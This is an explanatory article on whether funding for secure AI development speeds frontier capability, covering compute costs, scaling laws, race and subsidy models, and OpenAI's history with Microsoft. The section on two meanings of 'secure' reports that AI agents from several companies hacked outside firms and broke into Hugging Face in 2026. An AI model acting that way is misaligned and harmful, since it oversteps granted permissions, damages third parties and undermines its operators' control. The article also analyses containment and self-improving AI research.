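# Corporate and State Funding of Secure AI Development, and Whether It Speeds Up Frontier Capability

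## Money, computing power and secure development: the background

Frontier AI development means building general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies do most of it. Google and Meta pay for it largely out of their other businesses. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have no older business to draw on, so they raise money from investors, chip makers, cloud companies, banks and foreign state funds. Governments increasingly pay too, as customers and sometimes as part-owners.

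Some of this money comes with a promise about safety. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026), and their company presents itself as the careful alternative. Critics say that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns about the technology while advancing it as fast as anyone. The factual question behind this dispute is whether money raised in the name of safe or secure development makes dangerous capability arrive sooner.

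### What the money buys

A trained AI model is stored as a file containing a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Developers start with random weights and run text through the model. Software then adjusts every weight slightly so that the model predicts the next piece of text a little better, and repeats this an enormous number of times. One continuous process of this kind is called a training run.

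Compute is the computing power that the work uses, or the chips that supply it. Engineers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for the size of a run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the model processes. The six comes from about two operations per weight and token to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the weights.

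By this rule, training a hypothetical model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training, and in practice perhaps 40% of that. A single chip would need nearly 8,000 years to train the model, while 30,000 chips would need a little over three months. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the building, network and electricity cost extra.

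The final training run is also the smaller part of the cost. A developer first makes many trial runs to find out which methods work, and the training programme consists of these trials, the final run and the supporting work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI computing, estimates that most of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final runs. The size of one run can therefore be a misleading measure of effort. GPT-5's final run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the whole programme behind GPT-5 probably used more, since OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

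Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure from January to June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent in the same months of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Less than a third of the 2026 spending went on serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

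Anthropic's sales for the half-year were $16.3 billion, more than this whole bill, but it still needs outside money to pay for the computing power it has ordered. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute contracts will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver, more than twice its annual revenue at the pace of spring 2026.

### The forms in which capital arrives

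Capital reaches AI developers in several forms, and each gives the funder something different.

- Shares give the funder part-ownership, with a claim on the company's future value and, for some classes of share, votes.
- Convertible notes, which are loans that the lender may swap for shares, give a creditor's claim if the company does badly and an owner's gain if it does well.
- Cloud credit is computing time that a cloud company supplies in place of cash, and it gives that company a stake or a committed customer.
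- Leases give the owner of the chips a steady rent, and the owner keeps the chips.
- Guarantees, in which a third company promises to repay the lenders if the borrower cannot, give the guarantor a fee or orders for its own products.
- Grants give a government or foundation influence over which work gets done, through the conditions it attaches, but no ownership.
- Purchases by the state give it the use of the models and some bargaining power over the terms of use.
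- State shareholdings give a government what other shareholders get, and possibly a channel of influence over a company that it considers strategic.

Investors often do not control the companies they fund. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by "strategic business partners". A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust with no financial interest elects most of the board. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies together bought about $26.0 billion of the non-voting stock in November 2026. Any influence they have comes from other sources, chiefly the chips and data centres that Anthropic depends on.

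Much of the money also returns to the investors. According to Hindustan Times, Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and can expect at least $110 billion through 2036. Critics call these "circular deals", which is a fair concern for shareholders who want to know how much real demand there is. The circularity matters less for the pace of AI development, because the developer still gets the use of chips. The effect on that pace depends on whether the developer would have had those chips anyway.

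Guarantees are the form of funding that outsiders most easily overlook. In the deals that Hindustan Times describes, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chip maker Broadcom guarantees the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom has announced another of $63 billion. Because Anthropic is not the borrower, a count of the money it has raised will normally miss these sums, even though they give it the use of chips just as money from selling shares would.

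States take part in these arrangements as both customers and owners. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without restriction. Amodei refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Gulf states have bought stakes through state-backed companies. MGX, a technology investor from Abu Dhabi, joined OpenAI's funding round of November 2026, as Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu* reports. Humain, a Saudi AI company, put $3 billion into Elon Musk's xAI and became a significant minority shareholder, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

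### Two meanings of "secure"

People who ask for money for "secure" AI development may mean either of two things, and a developer can have one without the other.

One is protection against theft. Whoever copies the weights has the model, and has it without paying for the experiments or the training run. Running a finished model takes far less compute than making one. A criminal group, a rival company or a foreign intelligence service could therefore get, for the price of a break-in, what cost the developer billions. (RAND, an American research institute, grades defences on a scale from SL1, against amateurs, to SL5, against the most capable states.)

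The other is containment, which means keeping AI systems within the limits their operators set. This has become urgent because developers now use models as agents, which write and run programs and carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the summer of 2026 it emerged that agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had hacked outside companies, WKNO reports, and in November California sued OpenAI over the agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source software.

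An agent can do that kind of damage without anyone copying its weights, and a model that never oversteps its limits is still well worth stealing. Some measures, such as cutting a network off from the internet, help with both problems. But preventing theft means watching for people and data leaving the building, whereas containment also means dealing with what an AI system does using permissions that somebody deliberately gave it. A secure development environment, in the full sense, is a set of premises, networks, staff rules and monitoring that both prevents theft and contains AI systems.

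Containment failures can also affect the supply of capital. OpenAI had planned to list its shares in 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the listing after the Hugging Face incident. The company then sought $30 billion or more from private investors and later lowered its target to at most $20 billion, though Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* links the lower target to a general fall in AI shares.

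### When money counts as acceleration

Funding accelerates an AI capability only if the capability would otherwise have come later. The acceleration is the time between the date AI systems reach the capability with the funding and the date they would have reached it without. Researchers can observe only the first date, so when a company raises a great deal of money and then builds a more capable model, that doesn't show that the money sped anything up.

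The effect of funding also depends on whether we mean the date one developer reaches a capability or the date any developer first does. Suppose developer A would reach a capability in March 2028 and developer B in January 2028. If new funding moves A's date to February, the capability still first appears in January, unless the funding also leads B to hurry. Even if B's date stays the same, A's earlier date matters quite a lot to someone worried about how many companies have a dangerous capability rather than when it first appears.

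A particular sum might make no difference because another funder would have provided it. This is plausible for any one investor in Anthropic, whose shares sold to the public at $83, above the $70 to $78 the company had expected. It is much less plausible for all the investors together. A sum might also make little difference if chips are scarcer than cash. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, yet it describes itself as short of compute. If chip makers cannot produce more, an extra dollar for one developer mostly takes chips away from another.

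Unspent money still matters because a rich company can order chips years before they are made. Anthropic attributes some of its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. On that timing, new chips bought with the money it raised in November 2026 would start running around the end of 2027, and any acceleration would come later.

Funding secure development can even slow frontier progress. A grant might delay a model by moving good engineers from training to security work, and a funder might delay one by insisting on tests before each training run.

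Where money does bring a date forward, it can do so by three routes:

- Larger training runs: the developer puts more FLOP into a single run, which as a rule yields a more capable model.
- More experiments: the developer tries more ideas and finds better methods, so that the same capability takes less compute. This is algorithmic progress, and it can spread to other developers.
- More or faster rivals: the money founds a new competitor or strengthens an existing one, and the others speed up so as not to fall behind.

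The third route is the awkward one for safety-minded funders because it can operate even when the company they support behaves carefully. In September 2026 Amodei publicly urged the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to deliberately delay the most advanced models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) interprets the company's filing to mean that it will not do this alone. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to build AI that improves AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. If he is right, Anthropic's pace depends on its competitors' funding as well as its own.

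OpenAI and Anthropic often raise money from the same investors. At least 95 have backed both companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all hold stakes in both.

### The sums in 2026

After their third-quarter results, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned $720–740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. Capital expenditure is what a company spends on long-lived assets, which for the big technology firms now means mainly chips and data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes how the plans grew during the year.

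| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Together | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four firms spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before. Microsoft's October figure is $5 billion below its July figure because other companies delivered capacity late. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are spending more cash than their businesses generate. Their combined free cash flow was about negative $45 billion in the quarter, compared with positive $36 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times.

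In September 2026 the Inquirer, using data from the research firm PitchBook, reported that the two leading independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had raised more than $180 billion and more than $130 billion respectively. By comparison, Facebook had raised $2.4 billion before it went public, and Uber about $20 billion.

Both figures are already out of date. OpenAI took in roughly $11 billion more by early November. Anthropic listed its shares that month, and Anthropic (2026) reports that it received about $91.6 billion from the public offering, in addition to the $26.0 billion from its suppliers and partners. With the $141.1 billion it had raised by June, its total is about $259 billion before fees. OpenAI's total is less certain because $122 billion of it comes from a March round that the company announced as "committed capital", which may not all have been paid yet.

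Adding the developers' totals to the capital expenditure would count some money twice. For example, Anthropic pays Google for computing power, and Google builds data centres to supply it. Not all of the $720–740 billion goes to frontier AI, because cloud companies also build for thousands of other customers. Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top developers' control. However, their share is growing. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

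## Does large capital speed up capability? Measurements and models

Money makes AI more capable by buying chips, which supply the compute for experiments and training runs that produce better models. The effect can weaken at each step, because chip makers may have nothing left to sell, a much larger training run may produce only a slightly better model, and some work takes the same time however much a company pays.

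### From money to compute

Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Growth in the supply of AI chips has slowed. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The world's stock of AI compute has lately grown faster, at about 3.3-fold a year, but it can't keep growing faster than sales for long.

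The compute used in frontier training runs has grown even faster, by roughly 5x a year since 2020 (Epoch AI's likely range is 4x to 6x). The largest run Epoch knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute can grow faster than the stock of chips only while developers use a rising share of the world's chips for single runs or train for longer, and both have limits. Near those limits, one developer can still use money to get more compute by outbidding others, but spending can increase the industry's total compute only as fast as chip factories and power supplies expand.

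### What ten times the compute does to the error

Researchers describe the link between compute and model quality with a scaling law:

L = L₀ + k × C^(−a)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and C is the training compute. L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never perfectly predictable. The constants k and a are fitted to real training runs. The value of a determines how fast the removable part of the loss shrinks as compute grows.

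The best-known versions of this law date from 2020 and 2022. In the first, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. In the second, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the number of weights and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted the curve to small models of the modern type and got an exponent of 0.093. They compare this with 0.092 to 0.106 in a 2024 study, and with 0.154 in Hoffmann's, which used different text.

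With an exponent of 0.093, ten times the compute multiplies the removable loss by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81, a cut of 19%. With Hoffmann's exponent, the cut is 30%. Halving the removable loss takes about 1,700 times the compute with the first exponent and about 90 times with Hoffmann's.

Small falls in loss can go with large gains in what a model can do, so these returns may be better than they look. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares that score with training compute across models, and the slope implies that ten times the compute adds about 15 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a tenfold increase in compute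 adds about as much as a year of recent progress. This estimate is rough because the models differ in more than compute.

### An illustration: freezing the spending

Developers also improve their methods. Algorithmic progress of 3x a year means that the same capability takes a third of the compute it took the year before. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of the yearly gain. One from 2024 is 3x for the main phase of training, another is 3.5x for the whole process, and one from 2026 is 10x for the whole process. Effective compute, which is what matters for capability, is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods.

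Suppose training compute grows 5x a year and methods improve 3x a year, so effective compute grows 15x a year. If every developer froze its spending, chips would still get cheaper. If a dollar bought 1.3 times as much computing each year and methods kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow 1.3 × 3 = 3.9x a year.

Slowing growth from 15x to 3.9x a year roughly halves the pace of progress. Capability rises by similar steps each time compute multiplies by the same factor, so pace is proportional to the logarithm of yearly growth, and log 3.9 divided by log 15 is 0.50. If methods improve 10x a year instead of 3x, the frozen industry keeps about two-thirds of its former pace.

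The freeze in this example covers every developer, because if only one investor held back, others might take its place. The example also assumes that methods improve as fast on a frozen budget as on a growing one. This assumption affects the result more than any of the growth rates do.

### Do better methods need more compute?

Algorithmic progress may depend on compute in two ways. New methods may help only in large training runs, or researchers may need ever more compute to find them.

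Gundlach and colleagues tested the first possibility. Earlier researchers had estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team reversed the improvements of that period one at a time in a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Together, the changes they tested accounted for a gain of less than 10x. Even with generous allowances for changes they had not tested, they could explain less than 100x at small scale.

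They then trained models of different sizes. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, beat the older LSTM design by 7.9x at one level of loss and by 29x at a lower, harder one. The advantage grew with scale. When the team extended the curves to 2023 training budgets, they got a total gain of 3,360x. The move to Transformers and Hoffmann's rule for balancing weights and text, whose benefits both depend on scale, accounted for 88% of that gain in logarithmic terms.

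This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights. The analysis also leaves out improvements in training data and the reasoning methods that developers have introduced since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were paid to improve large runs. Under a lasting shortage of compute, researchers might look for methods that work well in small runs.

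*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is based on the second kind of dependence. In its model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. The paper studies the "time horizon", a measure from the research organisation METR of how long a task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, where a task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. Since compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that growth in one is proportional to growth in the other. Using OpenAI's projection of its own compute, the model predicts that AI systems will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than they would if the time horizon trend simply continued.

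The table applies these findings to the frozen industry. The third row assumes that the 88% share found for 2012–2023 still holds and that this share of the gain slows in step with compute. The last row assumes that the entire gain slows this way.

| Spending | Algorithmic progress | Yearly growth of effective compute | Share of former pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | 3x a year | 15x | 100% |
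| Frozen | Unaffected, 3x | 3.9x | 50% |
| Frozen | 88% depends on growing compute | about 1.7x | 20% |
| Frozen | All of it depends on growing compute | about 1.6x | 16% |

At 16% of the former pace, progress that used to take a year takes about six. If the difficulty is finding new methods, progress would not slow to this rate at once, because researchers would still have the compute they had when the freeze began. In the equations Cunningham and colleagues use, algorithmic progress in that case slows gradually towards the growth rate of research effort.

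METR's own researchers expected a milder effect. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) thought that compute limits would slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", and that developers would partly compensate by investing more in methods.

AI systems could also take over the research. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this would let progress speed up by itself, with the number of researchers and the amount of compute held fixed. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

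(algorithmic progress per unit of research growth) × (research effort gained per index point) × (index points gained per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

They put the first at about 1, because methods and research effort have both grown about 3x a year. They put the third at 6.5. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point on the index. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That comes to about 9% a point over the 16 points gained since early 2025, and the authors think the engineers overestimated.

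On this evidence, the loop does not yet sustain itself, and progress still needs purchased inputs. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI systems became much more useful to researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. If they cross it, freezing spending would do far less to hold capability back, and earlier funding would have mattered a great deal because it made them cross sooner.

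Capital also enters the model through another loop, in which more capable AI earns more revenue, revenue buys compute, and compute makes the AI more capable. A company funded only by its revenue has to earn the money before it can buy more compute. Outside investors let it buy the compute first, and Cunningham and colleagues note that the leading developers finance most of their spending from expected rather than current revenue.

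Whether compute would hold back automated researchers is unsettled. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily research labour can replace research compute, and got opposite results from two models. In the first, labour replaces compute easily. The second accounts for the growing size of experiments as the frontier advances, and in that model extra labour is almost useless without extra compute. The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, a rich developer's advantage is smaller than its budget suggests.

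### A smaller run behind a better model

GPT-5 is the most obvious counterexample to the claim that capability follows spending on compute. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, but it was better at many useful tasks, including coding.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop in training compute to a change of method. Developers first pre-train a model to predict huge amounts of text, then post-train it to carry out tasks well. Until recently, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training far more effective, so that a model needed roughly a tenth of the pre-training to reach the same performance. In Epoch AI's example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now match the performance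 that once took $200 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the training data and the compute for the necessary experiments. Competition also played a part. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as a disaster.

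The reply is that the final run is the wrong measure, because the programme as a whole probably grew. A shortage of compute for experiments also helped keep the final run small. More capital would have eased that shortage, but it could not have added the missing months.

The case weakens the first version of the illustration. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of less than 1.6x a year. The 5x trend describes the largest runs, which did not always produce the best models. A good deal of recent progress must therefore have come from better methods, and the effect of capital depends heavily on how much expensive experiments contributed to those methods.

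### Work that money cannot hurry

A company that doubles everything in a car factory can make twice as many cars. Doubling a research staff doesn't necessarily double the pace of research, as Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. If two teams do the same work, the second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. To go twice as fast, they have to divide the problem, and some problems don't divide well.

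Economists often model the rate of discovery as proportional to research effort raised to some power. If that power were 0.5, doubling the effort would raise the rate by only 41%.

In a METR experiment, AI agents spent money on making a small language model, NanoGPT, train faster. They found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Returns to spending on human contributors fell much more slowly. The experiment covered only one task, and the agents' results came from a single run, so it is weak evidence about returns at a large laboratory.

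*Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a forecast published before GPT-5, predicted that land-use rules, energy production and construction time would be among the constraints on scaling. Local opposition has since become another constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

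All of this reduces the effect of an extra dollar without eliminating it. A company with money can start the slow work earlier and pursue several research directions when it doesn't know which will succeed. But money mostly can't make up for a late start. A large investment therefore probably brings capabilities forward by less than its size suggests, and only after a delay.

### Hardware overhang

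Some people argue that holding back spending on AI would be pointless or even harmful, because chips would keep getting better and more plentiful while developers waited. When training resumed, developers could use all of this unused capacity, called a hardware overhang, at once, and capability would jump.

Frontier developers could draw on more compute. OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI's analysis of GPT-5 also noted that data centre construction continued while training runs stayed small, which leaves room for a sudden return to larger runs.

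The size of the jump depends on what stops. If developers keep the size of their training runs fixed for two years while the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing 3.3x a year, there will be about 11 times as much compute at the end. If they then scale up their training runs in proportion, the scores discussed above imply a jump of about 15 points, or about a year's progress at once.

But if the money for new chips also stops, only improvements in chips add compute. At 1.3x a year, they give 1.7 times the compute after two years, a gain of 3 or 4 points. The overhang argument is therefore a reasonable worry about pausing training while data centres keep growing, but a weak objection to providing less capital, because capital pays for the chips that would otherwise accumulate.

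Even the larger jump wouldn't make a capability arrive earlier than it would have without the pause. Developers would also have missed two years of experiments on large runs, and Gundlach and colleagues argue that some valuable methods are hard to recognise in small ones. The harm of an overhang is that society has less time to adjust between one level of capability and the next. A two-year pause might be worth the faster rise afterwards if people use it for security and testing.

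### A model of a race

Capital may also change how carefully developers work. Two formal models show how competition, and money given to one competitor, can affect safety. Neither model includes dates, so we cannot use them to determine whether funding makes a capability arrive sooner.

The earlier one is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Its assumptions are:

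- There are n teams, and each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e.

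The number e measures the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When μ is large, ability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Take the case where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is extra danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

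s = μ/(e × n),

or complete safety if this exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety.

When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's choice of safety level s depends on the capability gap Δ between the best team and the second best. The second team can win only by setting its safety at least Δ below the leader's, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). The second team gains nothing by undercutting the leader as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, which is higher when the gap is wider.

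In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take greater risks. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
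| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, knowing more about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, which surprised the authors. Adding teams usually does too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because a larger field then makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win.

This model doesn't include capital, but capital would affect several of its quantities. Founding another competitor raises n. Helping the second-placed team catch up narrows Δ, which makes the leader less careful even if the second team is conscientious. Money that widens the leader's margin makes the leader more careful. If computing power comes to decide the race almost entirely, large capital might also raise μ and make cutting corners on safety less tempting.

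The percentages mean little, because the model has a single finish line and every precaution in it puts a developer at a disadvantage. In practice, developers sell products along the way, and customers sometimes pay for reliability.

### A model of subsidies

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the price of compute into the model directly. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance (x) and safety (y). It then gets

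performance p = B × x^β

safety s = A × y^α × p^(−θ).

B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and β and α measure how strongly each responds to more compute. The important number is θ. When it is positive, more capable systems are harder to make safe, and if it is large, the difficulty rises steeply with capability.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. Its safety s is the odds that it causes no disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance that it causes none. The winner gets 1 if nobody causes a disaster, each developer loses d if anyone does, and everyone pays for compute. The paper finds the equilibria numerically and checks its claims over many combinations of parameter values, so the claims are regularities in the model rather than proven results.

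In the simplest case, all developers are identical. If each one multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, doubling both kinds of spending multiplies the odds of safety by 0.84 if θ is 1.5 and by 1.19 if θ is 0.5. In equilibrium, cheaper compute for everyone reduces safety exactly when θ is greater than α/β, meaning that performance grows faster than the ability to make it safe. Whether general subsidies for AI computing help or harm safety therefore depends on whether θ exceeds α/β, which nobody has measured well.

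The effect of subsidising one developer depends on the size of the subsidy. An enormous subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, whichever developer receives it, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer, which no longer has to race, spends its cheap compute on safety. A smaller subsidy can reduce safety because it improves performance without ending the competition.

Whether favouring the more cautious developer helps depends partly on what caution means. In one version, the cautious developer believes safety takes a lot of compute, while its rival believes safety is easy. Subsidising the cautious developer is better than giving the same subsidy to its rival if the gap between their beliefs is large enough and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the gap is modest, subsidising the cautious developer often does harm. The result also fails when every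 developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins.

In the other version, the cautious developer simply thinks a disaster would be worse than its rival does. It is then often better to subsidise the less cautious rival. A subsidy to the cautious developer puts pressure on the rival, which then cuts safety by more than the cautious developer can make up. If the rival gets the money instead, it has less pressure to cut safety, and the cautious developer doesn't sacrifice much safety to keep up.

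These results about caution compare subsidising one developer with subsidising its rival. A subsidy to the cautious developer can be better than the same subsidy to its rival and still be worse than no subsidy at all. The authors find a similar result for developers who differ in productivity. When safety gets much harder as performance rises, subsidising the more productive developer is better than subsidising the less productive one, but subsidising neither is best.

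The model favours funding the careful developer under conditions that don't fit today's industry very well. AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems in 2026, so a developer doesn't have to win a race to do damage. The benefit of an enormous subsidy depends on the developer wanting performance only to win, but real developers also earn revenue from performance. And no developer has such an enormous funding lead over all its rivals.

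## OpenAI and its corporate backers

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory funded by donations. Microsoft's money then gave it more computing power than its donors had paid for, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 within four years of the first investment. This makes OpenAI a good case for testing whether corporate capital speeds up capability development. However, Google, its main rival, was rich enough to pay for the same work, so it is difficult to tell how much difference Microsoft's money made.

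### What Microsoft's money bought

OpenAI received roughly $130 million in donations over its nonprofit years. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors, and that July Microsoft (2019) announced a $1 billion investment. The companies planned to build a computing platform on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI (2019) said would "scale to AGI". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

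Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said its work required "a lot of capital for computational power", according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI*. OpenAI did not want to earn that capital by building a product, because that would have changed its focus. It planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it.

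Microsoft was also worried about Google. In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to his superiors that the company was several years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning. The email became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google.

In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips exclusively for OpenAI. That same month OpenAI published GPT-3, which it had trained on Microsoft's machines. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so by the rule of thumb from the first section its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

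Microsoft invested again in 2021 and in January 2023, when it promised more supercomputers "to accelerate" OpenAI's research (Microsoft, 2023). It later told shareholders that it had committed $13 billion in total and had paid $11.6 billion of this by September 2025.

OpenAI and Microsoft designed a new supercomputer for GPT-4, and OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on it as a trial run. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Epoch AI estimates the training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over 60 times as much as GPT-3. Sam Altman has said it cost more than $100 million.

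A laboratory funded by donations could have afforded GPT-3's training run, which outsiders estimated cost several million dollars. GPT-4's training run alone would have used up most of the money donors had ever given OpenAI, not counting the experiments that led up to it. OpenAI could not have built GPT-4 when it did without a large investor, though that investor didn't have to be Microsoft.

### The original terms

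OpenAI limited what its investors could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, or $1 billion on $10 million, and the nonprofit would keep anything above that. OpenAI intended the cap to stop investors from owning the enormous profits that AGI might bring. The cap did little to discourage haste in the early years, because investors still gained from every extra dollar of profit until they reached it.

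Azure became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. According to GeekWire, OpenAI had used Azure since 2016 but had also worked with Google's cloud. Because it could no longer use other providers, OpenAI's growth depended on Microsoft's willingness to build data centres, however much money other investors offered.

The contract also limited Microsoft's licence to technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. This allowed the board to withhold the most powerful systems from Microsoft. It also gave Microsoft a reason to seek different terms, since it could lose access just as the technology became most valuable.

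### November 2023

The nonprofit's board formally had full control of OpenAI. It owed investors no duty to maximise profit, and Microsoft had no seat on it. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it.

Three days later Microsoft offered to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them, and Microsoft made clear that it had jobs for them. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and held a licence to its technology, so it could have rebuilt much of the laboratory in-house. Within five days of the dismissal OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

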